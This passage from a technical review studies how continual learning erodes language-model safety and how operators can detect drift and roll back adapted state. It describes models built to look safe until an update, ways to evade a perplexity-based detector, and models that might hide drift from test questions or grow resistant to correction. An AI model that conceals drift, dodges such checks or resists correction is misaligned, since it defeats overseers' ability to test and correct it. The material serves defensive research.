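The specially built models looked normal before the update step, and the specially built Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. After the step, they answered nearly all the harmful requests and got most of the trivia questions wrong. Wrong answers alone don't prove dishonesty, but the models had answered many of the same questions correctly before the update.

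The ordinary models stayed stable. Across three other sets of harmless examples, the largest decline in safety was in Mistral, from 85 to 79 percent. Mistral was more sensitive to step size, and it stopped producing usable text when the researchers made the step ten times as large.

The choice of examples also mattered for the specially built models. They too failed after an update step on similar instructions, but mostly kept their good behavior after a step on school mathematics problems, so testing them with only a mathematics update would have missed the failure.

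It is an open question whether anything like this arises naturally. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility. Their results on ordinary models are evidence against it, though they cover only two fairly small models and a single step. They think milder forms are possible, such as a model that fails after many harmless updates.

These stable results are compatible with those of Antonelli and colleagues, whose models trained on the harmful request itself, often for several steps, and had ten chances to give a harmful answer. Harmless texts and harmful requests can evidently push the weights in different directions, so we can't infer much about one from a test with the other.

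### Successive updates

The evidence on accumulation comes from longer training. Guo and colleagues adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to five subjects in turn, using 5,000 examples for each and starting each update from the model the previous one had produced. After each update, they averaged the model's refusal rate on harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias into a safety score out of 100.

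| Protection | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The unprotected model lost most of its score, even though none of the subjects were related to refusing harmful requests. It lost 13 points in the first update, 17 in the second and 18 in the third, so a test after one update would have underestimated the damage from later ones. Mistral-7B's score fell similarly, from 88.7 to 39.2 after three updates.

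The trend is more convincing than the exact scores. A starting score of 91.4 would require Llama-2 to get at least 74 percent on the truthfulness test, even if it were perfect on the other two, and 74 percent seems high for that model.

The models became more useful as they became less safe. Over three updates, the unprotected Llama model's average score on tests in medicine, law and code rose from 38.2 to 62.7. An operator who watched only those tests would have missed the decline in safety, so *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that developers assess safety separately from capability across successive updates.

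The order of the subjects made little difference here. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of the first three, and the unprotected model always ended between 40.5 and 44.9.

### What slows the decline

SafeAnchor protects a model's safety behavior by restricting the direction of its updates. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that most affect safe behavior. During training, it removes most of each gradient's component along those directions. If the gradient were (3, 4) and the safety direction (1, 0), full removal would leave (0, 4). After training on each subject, SafeAnchor also checks the refusal rate and briefly retrains the model on safety examples if the rate has fallen too far.

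After three subjects, the restriction on gradients raised the safety score from about 44 to 82, and the remaining parts added 3 more points. The protected model scored 61.4 on the subject tests, slightly below the unprotected model's 62.7.

SafeAnchor slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The protected model still lost about 2 points per update. At that rate, it would lose half its original score after 23 updates, though nobody has run the experiment that long. A personal adapter updated nightly would reach that point in under a month if each night's training did as much damage. That is unlikely, because each update in the experiment was a full training run.

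*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety behavior as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers trained models on mathematics, code and judging the sentiment of sentences, and compared several methods that help a network retain earlier skills. The best method stores harmful prompts with the safety-trained model's raw scores for each possible token, then penalizes the model for departing from those scores during later training. This requires the model to preserve its original responses in more detail than occasional training on example refusals would.

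This difference may matter for Gwern's proposal to mix a small share of older data into a personal model's training. In the SafeAnchor experiment, using safety examples for a tenth of the training data reduced the total loss over five updates from 66.5 points to 40.5. That reduction is too small for a model meant to keep learning for years.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to filter out the training samples that weaken safety behavior the most. This suits a service that collects conversations and trains on them later. It is harder to apply to a model that takes a gradient step on whatever it is reading, because skipping the update for a passage also means not storing that passage in the weights.

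*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns of the same gradual erosion in models that run on a user's own device and keep adjusting a LoRA adapter to local language and conditions. The SafeAnchor results make this a reasonable concern, but hundreds of gradient steps on medical questions are very different from small daily updates on a phone. The decline could be much slower, or training on one person's narrow range of conversations could have effects that training on textbook subjects doesn't.

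### TTT layers and Titans-type memories

The experiments above changed weights that had been fixed when the model learned to refuse. A TTT layer or Titans-type memory already updates during training, so a developer could keep those updates on during safety training, and the model would learn to refuse while its fast weights are changing.

Literature searches found no direct safety test of either design. The closest candidate is *Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026), which adds a Titans-type memory to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a finished chat model, and trains only the added parts, about 1 percent of the parameters. Because the original model had already learned to follow instructions, one could compare its responses to the same harmful requests with and without the memory. Pan and Behrouz instead measured speed, text prediction and performance on long documents.

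A model may stop refusing harmful requests even if its original weights don't change. In the first four layers, attention now covers only the current segment of text, and the memory supplies a compressed version of everything earlier. In a long conversation, those layers therefore receive a rule from the start only in compressed form. The later layers still have full attention, which may be enough to preserve the rule, but this would need to be tested.

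Ordinary safety tests of hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 already cover their constant fast-weight updates, at least for short texts, which provides some indirect reassurance. That reassurance is weaker for In-Place TTT and TTT-E2E, which change some of the MLP weights that also store knowledge from training. TTT-E2E also updates these weights using next-token prediction, the same loss as in the experiment with unmodified requests. Its outer loop prepares the model for such updates, which may or may not protect refusals. Testing the published TTT-E2E models wouldn't settle this, because their developers had not yet trained them to follow instructions.

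The theorem on updates also applies differently to these designs. If a TTT layer starts each session from the same weights, testers can check its behavior after updates by testing its outputs on long texts. But if the operator carries the fast weights over to the next session, the layer is in effect processing one very long text, which can span months, and testers can't try many texts of that length.

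A useful first experiment would give a safety-trained TTT model the same harmful requests at the start of a session and again after 100,000 tokens of harmless text. Repeating the experiment with updates stopped, as Hu did when measuring text prediction, would help separate the effect of the fast weights from that of a long context. A third run could start with fast weights left over from other sessions, a condition that ordinary tests don't include if the model resets its fast weights.

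## Saving, comparing and rolling back adapted state

If a model keeps learning from its users, its operator can't test every version in advance, but can save copies of the changed state and return to one if the model gets worse. Each copy, called a snapshot, contains everything that has changed through use. A diff compares the parameters or behavior of two snapshots, or of a snapshot and the tested model. A rollback replaces the current state with an earlier snapshot.

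### What a snapshot has to contain

Many models can't resume from their changed weights alone. Titans also needs its momentum, a running total of past gradients. The optimizers that train LoRA adapters usually keep similar totals, so an operator who wants to continue training an adapter has to save those too.

An adapter snapshot has to record the exact base model, because the adapter stores a difference *BA* from particular weights *W*. Adding the old *BA* to a new base model produces a combination nobody has tested. If an assistant keeps notes, the snapshot also has to include them, because the assistant's behavior depends on both its context and its weights.

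A diff should cover all these parts, and a rollback should restore them together. Restoring last month's adapter while keeping this month's notes produces an assistant that never existed before. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a paper on restoring AI agents, describes this as a general property of rollback, since the recovered system may combine state from different times.

### How servers save recurrent states

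Serving software already routinely takes snapshots of fast weights to save computing time. Suppose two prompts share their first 350 tokens, as in an example from Chen and colleagues. After processing the first prompt, the server can cut the attention cache back to 350 entries and reuse it for the second, but it needs a copy of the fast-weight matrices saved at or before token 350. If the latest such copy dates from token 300, the server must reprocess the last 50 shared tokens.

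The serving program vLLM saves such copies at regular intervals. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports intervals of 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B, another hybrid model. vLLM chooses the interval so that one copy takes up as much memory as the attention cache for the tokens in between. In four kinds of work, including chat and coding agents, 2 to 8 percent of the tokens that Qwen could have reused came after the last saved copy. Most shared text ends where an earlier turn of a conversation ended, so Wang and Wang save copies there instead. vLLM can now also transfer recurrent states between servers, so the copies aren't tied to one machine.

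Servers also need to restore earlier states within a single answer. In speculative decoding, a small, fast component guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses together. If the model accepts only the first two of three guesses, it has to continue from the state after the second. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) notes that a state update can't be reversed with little computation. A delta-rule update at full strength can't be reversed at all, because it completely replaces what the memory returned for that key. vLLM therefore stores a separate snapshot of the state for each guessed token.

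Liou and colleagues keep only one snapshot of the state and a log of up to 16 recent inputs to the layer. The current state equals the snapshot, reduced by the forgetting gates since then, plus the logged writes. The server discards a rejected guess just by moving the marker for the end of the log. On two models with about 120 billion parameters, this method had about 1.8 times the throughput of vLLM's speculative decoding and produced the same outputs apart from rounding.

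A snapshot with a log also suits long-lasting memory, because an operator can rebuild any state since the snapshot, or rebuild the final state with one input left out. But the servers' logs cover only a few tokens. Going back weeks would require a record of everything the model had learned from.

### What it costs to store a state for every user

The fast weights of Qwen3.5-4B take up 50.25 MiB per conversation, so storing one copy for each of a million users would take about 48 TiB. Keeping nightly copies for three weeks would take 21 times as much, about 1,006 TiB in total or 1 GiB per user, which a large company could afford.

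Designs that change a model's ordinary weights need more space. In the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model, about 88 million weights change during use. At two bytes each, they take up 176 megabytes, more than three times as much as the state of Qwen3.5-4B, a model about five times as large. An exact copy of a long conversation in Qwen3.5-4B would also need the attention cache, which adds about 3 GiB for 100,000 tokens, unless the server rebuilds the cache from the transcript.

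### Keeping one user's updates out of another's state

Rolling back one user's state works only if other users' updates haven't entered it. Keeping updates separate is difficult because servers get much of their speed from processing many users' tokens in one batch with the same weights, and with In-Place TTT each user soon has different weights. Careless batching can write one user's update into another's state. Serving users one at a time avoids this but is slow.

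*RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) labels every step with its owner, the version of the owner's state that it expects, and whether it reads or writes. A read uses the state without changing the version number. A write prepares a new state, which stays hidden until the step succeeds. The server then gives the new state to its owner and raises the version number by one. If the step fails, the owner keeps the old version.

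Suppose Ana's state is at version 7 and Ben's is at version 3, and both are due for an update. The server never mixes reads and writes in a batch, but both updates are writes, so it can compute them together and store the results as Ana's version 8 and Ben's version 4. It can also copy a state before a write it may have to undo, or split a state into two separate lines of versions.

Yang and colleagues tested this on an In-Place TTT version of Qwen3-4B, with eight texts in progress on one graphics processor.

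| Method | Tokens per second, all texts together |
|---|---|
| One text at a time | 29.5 |
| Three separate copies of the model | 79.8 |
| RW-TTT | 274.6 |
| RW-TTT, stress test with more updates | 174.7 |

RW-TTT was 9.3 times as fast as processing one text at a time and 3.4 times as fast as the separate copies, which used about the same amount of memory. Only 32 of the 4,096 steps in the main test were writes, but the method kept most of its advantage when updates were more frequent. The model's average RULER scores stayed within about 0.1 points of those from unbatched processing. The system passed all five tests in which the researchers deliberately introduced ownership or version errors. Memory is a tighter limit than speed, since at most seven texts fit on the processor with prompts of 16,000 tokens.

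The labels ensure that an update reaches the right person's state, but not that the update is good. If Ana's own documents made her assistant worse, RW-TTT would still store the result as her next version. An operator needs a diff to find out which version to return to.

### Measuring the distance between two versions

The distance between two sets of weights takes little compute to calculate and shows which layers have changed, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much the model's behavior has changed. For example, in the model *f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · *w*₁ · *x* with both weights at 1, changing them to 1.1 and 0.909 leaves every output almost the same. Changing both to 1.096 moves the weights about the same distance, roughly 0.135, but multiplies every output by about 1.2.

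Antonelli and colleagues instead test whether an update has made harmful answers more likely. The operator keeps a private list of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening words of an answer that complies. For each question, a program subtracts the perplexity of those words under the adapted model from their perplexity under the original. A positive difference means the update made those words more likely. The program divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation and flags the update if the result exceeds a threshold.

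Suppose perplexity falls by 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The score is 6/8, or 0.75, which would raise an alarm for Llama3 8B (threshold 0.56) but not for Qwen3 8B (threshold 0.77). The check doesn't use the text the model trained on, so an operator could run it on a personal model without reading the user's conversations.

Antonelli and colleagues set the detector's thresholds for four models on half of their cases and tested them on the other half. The detector caught every harmful update and raised false alarms on at most 2 percent of the harmless ones. This is a strong result, but the test was small. Each model had only about 50 harmless test cases, so 2 percent is one false alarm. At a 2 percent rate, a service that made a million harmless updates a night could get 20,000 false alarms.

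The harmful updates in the test were also the easiest kind for this detector to catch. Each one trained the model on harmful questions paired with the start of a compliant answer, which is almost exactly what the detector measures. Slow drift from ordinary use might produce a much weaker signal. Antonelli and colleagues also did not test attackers who know about the check. They expect that someone who learned or guessed the private questions could probably evade it by training the model to keep those particular answers unlikely.

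### A calibrated test for changes in disposition

A model can also drift in ways that have little to do with harmful requests, such as becoming reluctant to accept correction. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a change, and calculated the smallest drift detectable from the answers. Thirty questions test whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources or access, and 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each comes in six wordings. Another 35 are plainly harmful requests. A separate language model classifies the replies, and drift is the change in the percentage of replies that are acceptable.

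Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Kaplan first measured this variation by having 40 combinations of model and settings answer every question twice. On the questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed. A difference counts as drift only if it exceeds this noise. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched on, the test would detect a drift of about 3 points four times out of five. With reasoning switched off, or for Llama 3.1 8B, the drift would have to be between 6.5 and 11 points to be detected as often. Detecting drifts half as large would take four times as many questions.

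Kaplan then trained both models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a varying share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones to cause drift of known strength. The table shows the drift on the self-interest questions, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct answers.

| Share of harmful answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
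| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until almost all the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights showed a drift of 30 points when 75 percent were harmful. Just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of this drift. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. An operator who checks snapshots only with reasoning on could miss a large change until someone shortens the reasoning to save money.

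Harmful examples had less effect when they were placed in the prompt than when the model was trained on them. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the unmodified Qwen, its self-interest score stayed within a point of its score with correct exchanges. The comparison is uneven, though, because the fine-tuned model had trained on 6,000 examples, and Kaplan ran the prompt test only with reasoning on.

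It also matters which model an adapted model is compared with. Using one trained on correct answers isolates the effect of the harmful content, but users experience every change, whatever caused it. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Qwen's refusals of harmful requests by 31 points with reasoning off, and Llama's by 19. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, but they are a good reason to compare an adapted model with the tested original as well.

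Each snapshot should be compared with the tested model, not only with the previous snapshot. If a model drifted by half a point every night, no nightly change would stand out from the noise. After a week, though, it would be 3.5 points away from the tested model, which the most sensitive version of the test would probably detect.

Kaplan's full set has 395 questions, each asked twice, so testing one model takes 790 replies. Testing a million personal models every night would take 790 million replies a night, so an operator might test only a sample, or only models flagged by a check that needs less compute. Testing a copy and then deleting it keeps the original model from learning from the test.

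The evidence comes from two fairly small models, each tested after one deliberate round of training, so it doesn't show how well the test would track changes over many small updates. The questions also look like test questions, and a model that recognized them could hide its drift. Even if the model hides nothing, a pass applies only to the snapshot tested, because output tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after its next update.

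### Restoring an assistant after three weeks of drift

Suppose a personal assistant trains an adapter every night on its user's conversations. It also keeps notes, edits files, sends email and pays invoices. Over three weeks it grows more deferential until it stops pointing out mistakes in the user's plans. On day 21 the user notices, and the operator restores the adapter from day 0. The weights are now exactly what they were on day 0, but the notes, file edits, emails and payments from those three weeks remain.

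| What changed in three weeks | After the operator restores the adapter | What else the operator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and payments | remain | correct or compensate for each one |
| Files | remain | restore a backup, which also removes good edits |
| Notes and summaries | remain, and the assistant still reads them | review or restore them, including copies |
| Attention caches | may remain on the server | delete them |
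| Snapshots from later nights | contain some of the drift | test them or stop using them |
| Knowledge of the user's work | gone from the weights | train again on selected conversations |

Actions are the hardest to undo. *ACRFence* (2026) relates this to the output commit problem in computer science, in which a system can restore its own memory but can't take back what it has sent. A rollback can even make the assistant repeat an action. If the operator restores the notes from day 0 along with the adapter, the assistant may find an invoice from day 10 and pay it again. Payment software often catches duplicates by comparing requests, but in the paper's experiments, restored agents got past such checks because their new requests differed from the originals. The paper proposes having a second model compare each irreversible action with a record of earlier ones, but doesn't include a working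 version.

Leaving the notes alone avoids that problem, but if the assistant wrote "prefers not to hear objections" in week two, the restored adapter will still read that note in every session. If the nightly training also uses the old conversations, the assistant may learn the same deference again. Deleting one note may not be enough. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same content can survive in logs, summaries, search indexes, shared memories and learned skills.

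Caches are easy to overlook during a rollback. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of agents that had abandoned one line of work and returned to an earlier point. Cached keys and values from the abandoned work changed 25 of 63 decisions, even though its text was no longer in the request. Another reason to delete the assistant's old caches is that the drifted adapter helped compute them, so they no longer match the restored weights.

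Some changes should survive a rollback. If the user withdrew the assistant's access to a bank account on day 12, restoring everything from day 0 would bring the access back, a danger that Ding and colleagues also describe. Requests to delete data cause a similar conflict. If the user asks on day 15 to delete a conversation from day 2, the operator may have to destroy the snapshots that a later rollback would need, because every adapter since day 2 has trained on that conversation.

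It is also unclear which snapshot to restore, because the drift was gradual and no single night separates the good snapshots from the bad ones. If the drift had begun suddenly, the operator could find the last good snapshot by binary search in at most five rounds of testing. At half a point a night, the first three snapshots would probably pass even the most sensitive version of Kaplan's test, so restoring the third would keep 1.5 points of drift along with three nights of learning. An operator who kept only the last 14 nights would have no unaffected snapshot.

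Returning to day 0 also discards three weeks of names, projects and corrections. The operator could instead retrain the day-0 adapter on the stored conversations, leaving out those that caused the drift. This requires a complete log, such as the one Gwern proposes for personal models, and some way to identify the harmful conversations. If the user responded a little more warmly each time the assistant agreed, nearly all of the conversations contributed to the drift. The retrained adapter would also be a new version that needs its own tests.

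*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a compromise for agents on long tasks. It restores the agent's context and working environment together but keeps a memory of what the agent learned from the failed attempts. This works well when the failure is a broken program and the agent has learned to avoid repeating the same repair. If an assistant has drifted, however, the lessons come from a version the operator no longer trusts, so someone would have to check them before the restored assistant reads them.

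Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found some form of rollback in only 27. Some restore stored facts, some undo half-finished tasks, and the fewest reverse effects on the outside world. None of the works reported how well recovery succeeded after an agent's memory was corrupted, or what resources it required.
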